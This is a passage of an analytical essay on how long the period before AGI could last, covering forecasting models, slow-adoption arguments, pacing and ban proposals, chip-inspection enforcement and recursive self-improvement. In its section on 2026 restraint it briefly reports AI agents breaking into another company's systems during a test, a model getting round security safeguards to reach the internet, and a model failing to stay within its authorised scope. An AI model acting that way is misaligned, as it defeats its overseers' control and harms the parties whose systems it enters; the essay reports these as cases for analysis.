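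### How long a missing idea could take

Suppose that AGI needs one new idea, that the idea is equally likely to turn up in any year, and that the average wait is 20 years. The chance that the wait, T, will be longer than t years is then

P(T > t) = e^(−t/20)

If the average wait for the idea is 20 years, the chance of waiting more than 25 years, about a generation, is e^(−25/20), or about 29%. The interval has already lasted four years, so a wait that long would make it at least 29 years. The idea would still be more likely than not to arrive within 14 years, because a few very long waits raise the average to 20.

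The formula is sound, but the 20 is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Average wait | Even chance of arriving within | Chance of waiting more than 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.5 years | 0.7% |
| 10 years | 7 years | 8% |
| 20 years | 14 years | 29% |
| 40 years | 28 years | 54% |

History does little to narrow the estimate of how long the next breakthrough would take, because the average gap between past ones can be five years or fifty, depending on which ideas are counted. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, the ancestor of today's neural networks, in the late 1950s, and more than half a century passed before AlexNet showed what such networks could do with enough data and computing power. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, came five years after AlexNet.

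The number of missing ideas is just as uncertain. If AGI needs two, each with an average wait of 20 years, and researchers can't start looking for the second until they find the first, the chance of waiting more than 25 years rises to 64%. If either of two ideas would be enough, it falls to 8%. These figures apply only if something is missing. Someone who gives that a 50% chance, and otherwise expects AGI well within 25 years, should halve the 29% figure for a single missing idea.

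Most of the sceptics' own dates are earlier than the calculation might suggest. In late 2025 Sutskever guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away, which would make the interval roughly eight to 23 years long. Ruthenis thought the missing piece would probably arrive in the 2030s and definitely didn't expect it to take 50 years. To expect an interval of several generations, someone would have to believe both that language models will stall and that the missing ideas are numerous or very hard to find. Few of the sceptics have argued for the second claim.

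### Why the wait could be shorter

There is little direct evidence that present methods are about to stop working. Transformer calls the case against scaling "just a hunch", and sceptics with similar hunches have been wrong before. Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. The AI100 panel lists mathematics and software development among the fields that people had believed to be beyond AI's reach. Models do still state falsehoods with confidence, as Marcus said they would, and the next limit that sceptics propose could be real. But repeated mistakes of this kind are a reason to put less trust in the next claim that progress is about to stall.

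In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one reader counted the days between OpenAI's main models: 248 from GPT-1 to GPT-2, 469 to GPT-3, and 1,020 to GPT-4. Each gap was about twice as long as the one before, which put GPT-5 in September 2028. Wyeth replied that if the gaps kept growing like this, progress would soon take decades. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about three years before the projected date. This is only weak evidence against the predicted slowdown, because a company can call any model GPT-5.

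Language models were an obscure research topic in 2018, and seven years later they were passing expert exams. One argument on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, is that anyone who forecasts several more decades before AGI has to explain why the next seven years will bring so much less progress, even with far more people and money in the field. Progress could slow because spending cannot keep growing as fast as it did, or because exams were the easy part. Both explanations are reasonable, but someone who expects a stall needs at least one of them to be true.

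It is also possible that AGI does not depend on a single missing idea. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, participants made 21 separate innovations, which touched almost every part of the model and together cut the training time by a factor of 15. If AGI comes from many improvements of this kind, a formula for when one idea will arrive does not apply. Ruthenis objects that nobody invented the aeroplane by improving carriages. The history of language models gives some support to both sides, since the transformer was a real invention but drew on several earlier ones.

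AI may also help to find whatever is missing. If research goes 1.7 times as fast from now on and ideas arrive faster in proportion, an average wait of 20 years becomes about 12, and the chance of waiting more than 25 years falls from 29% to 12%. Lifland and colleagues inferred that 1.7-fold pace for Anthropic. But ideas may not speed up as much as the rest of research. If models lack the ability to have new ideas, they will speed up every step except the one that matters here. Even so, people who can test ten ideas in the time that one used to take should find a good one sooner, even if they have to think of all ten themselves.

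A stall could also end suddenly. While researchers look for the idea, companies will probably keep building data centres and collecting data, and whoever finds it could use all of that at once. Ruthenis expected a catastrophe within a year of the discovery unless people acted to prevent it. Several of his readers thought this far too confident, because it would require more progress in one year than the field had made in the previous eight. Even a slower ending might come without much warning. In the simple model above, the chance of finding the idea within the next year stays at about 5%, even after fifteen years without success.

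## Why general ability may arrive piece by piece over decades

The interval could last for decades even if AI never stops improving. General ability may be a large collection of separate abilities, many of which take years of practice and investment to build. AI might then master bookkeeping in one decade and running a hospital in the next, without needing a missing idea or making a sudden jump at the end. The best-known defenders of this view argue for it in different ways and disagree widely about dates. One gave even odds that AI would fully automate remote work by about 2045, and another chose 2150 for human-level AI.

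### Abilities that come only from use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change a great deal, but slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish between methods, applications and adoption. A language model is a method, a code editor with a language model inside it is an application, and adoption happens when programmers change how they work to use the editor. Methods can improve as fast as researchers can manage in a laboratory, but applications and adoption involve customers, habits and laws.

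They also think that AI can gain some abilities only through use, so their argument concerns when AGI will exist as well as how AI diffuses. Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down, so a model can't learn it from text. The model has to do the work and be corrected, perhaps separately in each industry or even each firm, because firms are reluctant to share their data. Learning which drug or economic policy works takes experiments on people, which societies limit for good reason.

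One of their examples is a tool that the hospital software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, then missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly relying on diagnoses doctors had already begun to make. The developers could have caught this mistake with more care, but it shows how much a test can leave out.

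In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project, published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone will build this in a laboratory by scaling up language models. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. If some of those jobs are purely mental, the interval would last beyond 2075, but their prediction doesn't separate mental jobs from manual ones.

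They also argue that AGI will keep receding, because when machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to other work, which changes the set of economically valuable tasks. That is true if AGI means AI that can do all valuable work. The argument matters much less if AGI is defined by a fixed list of mental abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it.

### The cost of ordinary competence

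Ege Erdil made a different argument in 2025, when he was a researcher at Epoch AI. He starts from Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that computers are good at things people find hard, such as arithmetic, and bad at things a small child does easily, such as crossing a cluttered room. The usual explanation is that evolution refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years but had almost no time to refine arithmetic, so the brain is a poor calculator that machines easily beat.

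Erdil infers that machines will lose most of their advantage in speed and cost as they take on work the brain does well. He estimates that computers do arithmetic billions of times faster than people and translate about a thousand times faster, but that AI agents do web research less than ten times faster. He expects machines to be even slower and more expensive at jobs that take many steps and combine text with images and long histories.

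He therefore thinks that automating all remote work will take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it now. He guesses that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would give humanity roughly 2,000 times the computing power of all Nvidia's data centre chips at the end of 2024. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, then in 20 years AI will have about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

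Erdil also calculates how long spending on AI chips would take to match what employers pay for work that can be done remotely. He estimates that pay at about $20 trillion a year worldwide, while buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. Closing the gap takes 7.6 doublings, or less than eight years if sales double every year. But fast growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled yearly in the 1990s, and then its growth rate fell by a factor of ten. Erdil thought AI's growth rate could plausibly fall by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes 1/0.7 years, the one after that 1/0.7² years, and so on. In that case, the 7.6 doublings take more than 30 years.

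His median was about 20 years. But even he, a defender of long timelines, gave a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years, which would end the interval by 2035. The slowdown he expected had not appeared by August 2026, when Nvidia reported that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year.

Erdil also forecasts an event that would come after AGI first exists. A company needs only enough computing power to run one artificial worker to show that such a worker can do any remote job. Running enough of them to replace everybody takes far more, and most of Erdil's calculation about brains concerns this wider replacement. The paradox is also disputed. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, includes one from January 2026 in which Narayanan calls the paradox "neither true nor useful". People can therefore accept Narayanan's case for slow progress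 while rejecting Erdil's.

### Hanson's century or more

The economist Robin Hanson expects a much longer interval. He left graduate school in 1983 because new AI demonstrations had convinced him that machines would soon think as well as people, but he learned over nine years in AI research that they wouldn't. He now believes that impressive demonstrations come along every decade and reveal little about how far AI has left to go. He prefers to judge progress by income. Far more income goes to human workers than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and more to computers than to AI, whose share has long been tiny and has risen very slowly. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he extended that pace and put his median estimate for human-level AI at roughly 2150. He was "pretty sure" it wouldn't come within 30 years and offered to bet on it. He wrote this when GPT-3 and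 the image generator DALL-E were the new demonstrations.

Hanson also argued against expecting AGI surprisingly early in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). Suppose the average wait for AGI is 200 years. If it depends on one discovery that is equally likely in any year, the chance that it comes within 25 years is 12%. But Hanson thinks innovation consists mostly of small steps. If AGI takes 100 steps, one after another, averaging two years each, the quick and slow steps largely cancel out. The standard deviation of the total is then 2 × √100 = 20 years, only a tenth of the average, and arrival within 25 years is practically impossible.

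The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't support the 200 years. If AI halves the time each step takes, it halves the whole wait, and a route made of many small steps gives AI many chances to speed up the work. AI's share of pay is also a poor warning sign if it grows exponentially. A share that starts at 0.1% and doubles every year is still below 7% after six years, then passes half in the ninth. Hanson's evidence from experts is also out of date. He said in 2019 that he would be very surprised to find an AI researcher with broad experience who thought the field was almost there, but by late 2026 Paul Christiano and several others fitted that description. His record of past booms remains a reason for caution, though each of those booms ended with machines that could do far less than today's.

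### Thirty years of self-driving cars

Automated driving took decades to go from an impressive demonstration to a dependable service. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a trip across the United States, while the researchers on board worked the pedals. In 2005 a Stanford car drove itself 132 miles through the Mojave Desert to win a government race, and in 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo. In 2020 Waymo opened a driverless ride service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix.

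Most of that time went on rare situations. A car that can handle an empty motorway still has to cope with a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a mattress in the road. Each is rare, but there are so many kinds that a car meets one of them fairly often. This is what engineers call a long tail. It takes a great deal of driving to find these cases, and even more to show that the car deals with them safely. If a car has a fatal crash with probability *p* in each mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

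n ≈ 3/p

Roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles Americans drive, so a company needs about 240 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars are at least as safe. Waymo's 200 million miles would fall slightly short even if none had included a fatal crash. A company can learn a lot from simulation and minor crashes before then, but a flaw that appears once in a hundred million miles stays hidden for a long time.

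Once the cars were reliable enough, the service grew quickly. Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week less than two years later, with a fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. By September 2026 the service covered 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October the company added nearly 250 square miles across five markets within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). California's regulator counted a record 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September. But the cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, as Hubbard (2026) points out in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

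Waymo's service is still small, and its cars still have trouble with rare situations. At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo would need about 500 years to complete as many trips as Uber did in 2025. Liberal.gr reports that federal agencies were investigating how the cars behave around school buses, and that San Francisco's police and firefighters sometimes have to deal with stuck cars.

### Where the comparison with driving fails

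Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to show why learning from the real world is slow. A program can teach itself chess in hours because losing a game does no harm, but a car's developers must keep each round of practice small enough to be safe. The car also has to be very good before anyone can take their hands off the wheel. Language models are somewhere in between. A bad paragraph or a broken program usually harms nobody if someone checks it first, so people can use a model while it is still unreliable, and its developers can learn from the failures.

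The twenty years it took to automate driving don't imply another twenty for each profession. Waymo's experience comes from about 3,000 cars on the roads of certain cities, while ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day on almost every subject. Improvements to a language model also apply across fields. A model that gets better at following instructions does so in both law and chemistry, whereas Waymo's system learned only to drive.

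The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* challenges the comparison more fundamentally, pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the world can't be what makes learning take decades. Self-driving cars took so long because their software needed so much data to learn, and software can improve to need less. This seems correct about driving but is less convincing about drug trials, where even a perfect learner has to wait for the patients to get better or worse.

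The comparison still holds fairly well for agents that act without supervision, because an agent that deletes the wrong files or pays the wrong supplier does damage before anyone can check its work. Both sides of the Asterisk statement said they wouldn't be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent may book an inconvenient flight but will almost never book one to London by mistake and report success. The statement predates METR's findings on Anthropic, which moved the AI Futures Project's dates much earlier, but faster research doesn't by itself make an agent reliable.

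### What firms have gained so far

The economic figures look more like the slow spread of electricity than the arrival of a new kind of worker. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so little that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. US Census Bureau surveys found that about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. If that share kept rising by six percentage points a year, it would take more than eleven years to reach 90%. Growth could be faster than that, since new technologies often spread more quickly midway through their adoption, but the surveys count a firm as using AI even if only part of it does.

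Firms can also use AI heavily and still gain little, if it speeds up only part of their work. Suppose that coding takes up a share *f* of the work behind a software release, and that AI makes it *s* times as fast. Total output is then multiplied by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding were a third of the work of making software and AI made it three times as fast, output would rise by only about 29%. Even instant coding would raise output by no more than 50%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and get it approved. These numbers are invented, but Narayanan and Kapoor reported in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that studies of professionals using AI usually found a modest benefit, and that AI mostly helped people do their jobs without replacing them.

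### Whether slow adoption means that AGI is late

Adoption comes after invention, so these figures are weak evidence about when AGI will exist. Slow adoption makes a long interval more likely only if AI has to be used in the real world to gain the abilities it lacks.

Practice in the laboratory was largely enough for AI to learn mathematics and coding, but so far it hasn't been enough for AI to learn to judge which research is worth doing. AI is already used in AI research, which may be the job that matters most for the length of the interval. The AI Futures Project points out that AI laboratories are lightly regulated and skilled at using their own models, so the usual barriers to adoption hardly apply to them. An AI system could learn to do research by working inside Anthropic while hospitals were still deciding whether to buy one.

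The group also argues that the most eager users set the pace of adoption. Epic's tool needed a hospital's approval, a contract and staff training, but a doctor can ask a chatbot for advice without telling anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor, replying to critics in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Each figure may be right for its survey's question, but the two sides disagree so much about current use that they are unlikely to agree on forecasts for 2045.

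An AI that could fully substitute for a worker should spread faster than any tool. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around them, whereas a firm could give such an AI a login and a manager and expect it to work out the rest. Regulators and unions could still slow its spread, but the AI would do much of the work of adapting. Narayanan and Kapoor accept most of this. They agreed in the joint statement that strong AGI, if built and deployed within a decade, wouldn't be a normal technology, because it could move to new tasks as quickly as people do.

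They answer that such a system won't appear so suddenly. They told readers disappointed by GPT-5 not to count it as support for their view, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep improving rapidly. They also don't think that AI improving its own design would remove the obstacles outside it, though they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) restated the thesis that human and organisational change will limit the pace of society's transformation more than AI's capabilities will. This thesis could be true even if AGI arrived in 2027.

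Narayanan and Kapoor's case for a long interval therefore depends on how quickly AI could learn a job by doing it. A new employee also arrives without a firm's tacit knowledge and picks up most of it within months. An AI that learned as fast, and could share what it learned with its copies, would need only months for most of the practice that they expect to take decades. Today's models can't do this because they lack continual learning. If researchers solve that problem soon, the 50-year forecast loses most of its support, except for work where it takes a long time to find out whether a decision was right.

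## Whether the interval could be held open on purpose

Even if researchers find a way for AI to learn a job by doing it, governments could forbid anyone to use that method to build AGI, and the interval would then last as long as the ban did. The forecasts of AGI in 2027 or 2028 assume no major slowdown, so a serious agreement to slow down would make them wrong even if they are right about the technology. Some people who want such an agreement hope to stop short of AGI for the foreseeable future, while others would settle for an extra year or two to make it safer.

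### Keeping tools and forbidding general agents

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) proposes that governments close the "gates" to AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose. Only AI with all three properties would be illegal. Companies could still build self-driving cars and programs that predict the shapes of proteins, which are narrow, and chatbots that answer questions on every subject but don't act on their own.

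Aguirre would enforce the limit mainly by capping computing power. Nobody could use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model, or run one faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. (A data centre running at 10²⁰ operations a second would reach 10²⁷ in about 116 days.) Developers of a system with all three properties would also be liable for any harm it did, even if they had been careful. On the essay's website, Keep the Future Human, he says people could go beyond the limit later if they had strong safety guarantees and had discussed it worldwide.

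Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, thought a ban might not be necessary. He argued that very advanced AI could be a large collection of services rather than a single mind with its own aims. Each service would do a limited task, such as translating a contract or designing a part, and some would help develop new services. Agents would be one product among many. Drexler later judged, in *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, that this picture fitted the era of language models quite well, although the technology had surprised him.

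In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would be trained to explain the world and not to pursue goals. One part would produce possible explanations of what it observes, and another would use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Scientists could use it for research, and companies could use it to check their agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and other software would block the action if that chance was too high. But the design wouldn't prevent a rival from building an agent without this check, so it would need a law like Aguirre's to prolong the interval.

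A world that built only AI tools might still reach AGI. If Drexler's services could together do every mental job, they would meet the definition used here, even if nobody had built a single agent that did them all. Aguirre would cap general capability at about the human level, which is roughly where the interval ends. His plan would keep the interval open mainly because a person would still have to direct every long piece of work.

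### Delays of months and years

Dario Amodei wants far less time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used it to make their models safer. He said that pacing doesn't mean halting, and proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states.

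In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed a legal speed limit. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A regulator could lengthen the wait.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what this would achieve. He also assessed two steps that Anthropic took voluntarily: a 14-day version of the same wait and a six-week delay to its next large training run. His figures are medians, and he considers those for the longer wait highly uncertain.

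| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training run postponed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | TED-AI | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | TED-AI | 3.5–5 months |

Postponing the training run makes so little difference because Anthropic's researchers carry on with smaller experiments and can use what they learn when the run starts. A wait between models slows the research itself, but the company loses only the extra speed that the new model would have provided, because the previous one keeps working in the meantime. By these estimates, even the 90-day wait would gain less than half of Amodei's lower figure of one year. Lifland would prefer a limit on the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

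The AI Futures Project's own plan, *AI 2040*, is much more ambitious. It describes a scenario in which American and Chinese government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, reads it as a case for replacing laboratories' voluntary promises with a treaty on computing power. The plan wouldn't necessarily delay AGI until 2040, because superintelligence is a later milestone. If AGI did take that long, the interval would last about 18 years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it, so even this plan isn't meant to hold the interval open for generations.

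### What restraint amounted to in 2026

Companies slowed down in 2026, usually after something went wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of trial-and-error training on hold until the 28th. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

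Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI's broadest pause came in September, when it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained access to the internet. The pause probably lasted less than two months, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* describes it as temporary and notes that still more powerful models followed. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. But keeping a finished model from the public doesn't lengthen the interval, since even an unreleased AGI would end it.

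Anthropic's latest delay moves the start of training from November to January. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Amodei called it a precaution and promised to extend it if he wasn't satisfied by then. This is a better precedent than the emergency pauses because no recent accident forced Anthropic to wait, but the delay is still only weeks long.

Governments have imposed no delay. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. That month, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on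 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). According to the US Treasury secretary, they did agree that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but that rule would not limit how fast either country's laboratories could develop AGI.

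On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. The limits would rise as safeguards improved, and laboratories would set them partly by a model's perplexity:

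PP = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal does not specify an initial limit, who would check it, or a penalty for breaking it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A cap on superintelligence would also still allow AGI, which falls below that level.

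For the interval to last 25 years, AGI would have to arrive no earlier than November 2047. If AI could otherwise automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027, as the AI Futures Project thinks quite possible, people would have to hold it back for about twenty years. Lifland expects the 60-to-90-day wait to cause a delay of at most five months, which is 2% of that time. But attitudes changed quickly in 2026. Within three months, the heads of both leading laboratories publicly asked for limits on their own products, so the delays of weeks achieved so far may be a poor guide to what governments would do after a worse accident.

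### Why companies turn tools into agents

In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that a policy of building only tools would be unstable. His first reason is that competition will tempt employers to remove people wherever they slow the work down. A program that recommends trades has to wait for someone to approve them, and by then a rival's program that trades by itself may have taken the profit.

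His other reason is that choosing one's own actions makes learning more efficient. Suppose a system is looking for the temperature at which a new alloy melts, among 1,000 possible values. If it picks its own tests, it can try the middle value, discard half the range, and repeat, which takes about ten tests. If it is given results for random temperatures instead, it would usually need hundreds to find the answer as precisely. Gwern made the same point about choosing what to read, which examples to train on and how long to think about a problem. If he is right, when a company rules out agents, its tools will also be less intelligent.

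The companies' conduct since 2022 supports him. Within four years, they turned chatbots that only answered questions into agents that work through hundreds of steps. The conversion is easy because a chatbot mainly needs a harness to carry out the commands it writes. Limits on training wouldn't prevent this, so a ban on general agents would also have to cover how people run their models.

A tool might keep part of the learning advantage. Something like Scientist AI could rank possible experiments by how much each would reveal and leave a person to run the best one, which would be slower but lose little information. Drexler's approach also allows agents with narrow jobs, such as one that books a flight and then stops. Gwern's argument about commercial pressure is much stronger against voluntary restraint than against a law. As with insider trading, a trading firm gains nothing from using a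 faster agent if it expects to be caught and the penalty is larger than the profit.

### Rival companies and rival governments

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether other laboratories follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Competition law also restricts agreements between companies to slow down together. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that Amodei's plan needs an antitrust exemption from the US government. Evaluators inside the companies could help establish trust, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

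Rivalry between states is the harder problem. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The Chinese suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants to slow down without letting China overtake and so also supports tighter controls on the chips it can buy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Those controls may protect the American lead, but they make it harder to persuade Beijing to accept a treaty. Lifland thinks the slowdown needs to last many years, far longer than the American lead, so he sees an agreement with China as probably necessary.

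Such an agreement isn't close. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). In Shenzhen, Xi asked for AI to remain under human control, but Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*). A reader of *AI 2040* objected that an American government frightened enough of superintelligence to make a deal with China would probably also take over the AI companies, which the scenario leaves out.

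### How long inspectors could enforce a ban

People who think a treaty could work base much of their hope on controlling the supply of chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the best AI chips, so a few governments could control new supplies at the source. Inspectors could look for existing chips in data centres, which use too much electricity to hide easily. They could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded signal. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal can't travel faster than light.

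Smuggling is already a concern under export controls, and research would be harder to police than hardware. Amodei compares his speed limit to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles. Satellite images could show how many missile silos a country had, but they can't show what a data centre is computing, so inspectors would need access to the machines or to records that nobody could fake.

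Better algorithms and chips would also make the forbidden system cheaper each year. Say it takes N chips to build one today, inspectors can reliably find any group of at least D chips, and the number needed falls by a factor of g each year. The time until someone could build the system in secret is

T = ln(N/D) / ln(g)

For illustration, let N be 100,000 and D be 1,000.

| Yearly fall in chips needed | Time until inspectors could miss it |
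|---|---|
| By a factor of 3 | 4 years |
| By a factor of 2 | 7 years |
| By a factor of 1.5 | 11 years |
| By a factor of 1.2 | 25 years |

If inspectors could find groups of just ten chips, all these times would double. Even so, a cap on computing power would be unlikely to last a generation unless it also slowed research into building AI with less computing power. It might well slow that research, because many ideas can only be tested in large experiments, and investors would have less reason to pay for methods that nobody could legally use at full scale. The AI Futures Project's plan also restricts dangerous research on algorithms. Governments could go further and dismantle the chip industry, but a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would then give its owner a bigger advantage, since nobody else would have anything comparable.

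The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that governments can restrict a dangerous technology for generations. It has been in force since 1970, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. But the treaty came after the first bombs, and building a bomb still takes scarce material and a large industrial plant. A trained AI model is a file that anyone who steals it can run with enough computers.

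## Whether faster AI research keeps feeding on itself

Without a ban or a speed limit, the length of the interval depends heavily on whether AI's help with research compounds. Better models speed up research, but ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If that difficulty grows faster than AI's ability to find new ideas, each round of improvement takes longer than the last and the speed-up fades.

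### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Economists who study innovation put both effects into one equation. Let S be the quality of a company's AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of ability, and let R be research effort. Then

S'/S = c × R^a × S^(−b)

The left side is the growth rate of S, and c is a constant. The exponent a is the return to effort. If a is 1, twice the effort makes software improve twice as fast; if it is lower, some of the extra effort goes to waste, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b says how much harder the next improvement becomes as the software gets better. In industries from farming to semiconductors b is well above zero, so steady growth takes ever more research, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). (Recursive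 self-improvement is the usual name for AI improving AI.)

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire researchers and buy computers. If AI does all the research, and software that takes half the computing power to train also takes half as much to run, then R doubles whenever S does, because a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. S then grows at a rate proportional to S^(a−b), and each doubling of S takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before.

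If b − a is −0.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. Say the first takes a year. The second takes about ten and a half months and the third about nine, and the total for all of them, however many there are, is

1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7 years

If b − a is +0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and the total has no limit.

| b − a | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for the first ten |
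|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| +0.2 | 3.5 years | 20 years |

A small difference in the exponents determines whether ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take six years or twenty. The difference matters much less if AGI is only a few doublings away. Three doublings take 2.6 years in the first row and 3.5 in the last, so the interval could end soon even if research never feeds on itself strongly enough to keep accelerating.

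The growth in the first row cannot continue forever, because it would make software infinitely good before the end of the eighth year. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), calls this pattern hyperbolic growth and notes that in finite natural systems, frictions usually slow it long before it reaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows when those frictions would begin to slow AI research, and they would not affect the interval if they began after AGI.

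### Work that stays at human speed

The equation makes fast growth look less likely if AI does only part of the research, for the same reason that faster coding alone does little to raise a software firm's output. If a fifth of the work stays at human speed, research as a whole can become at most five times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly.

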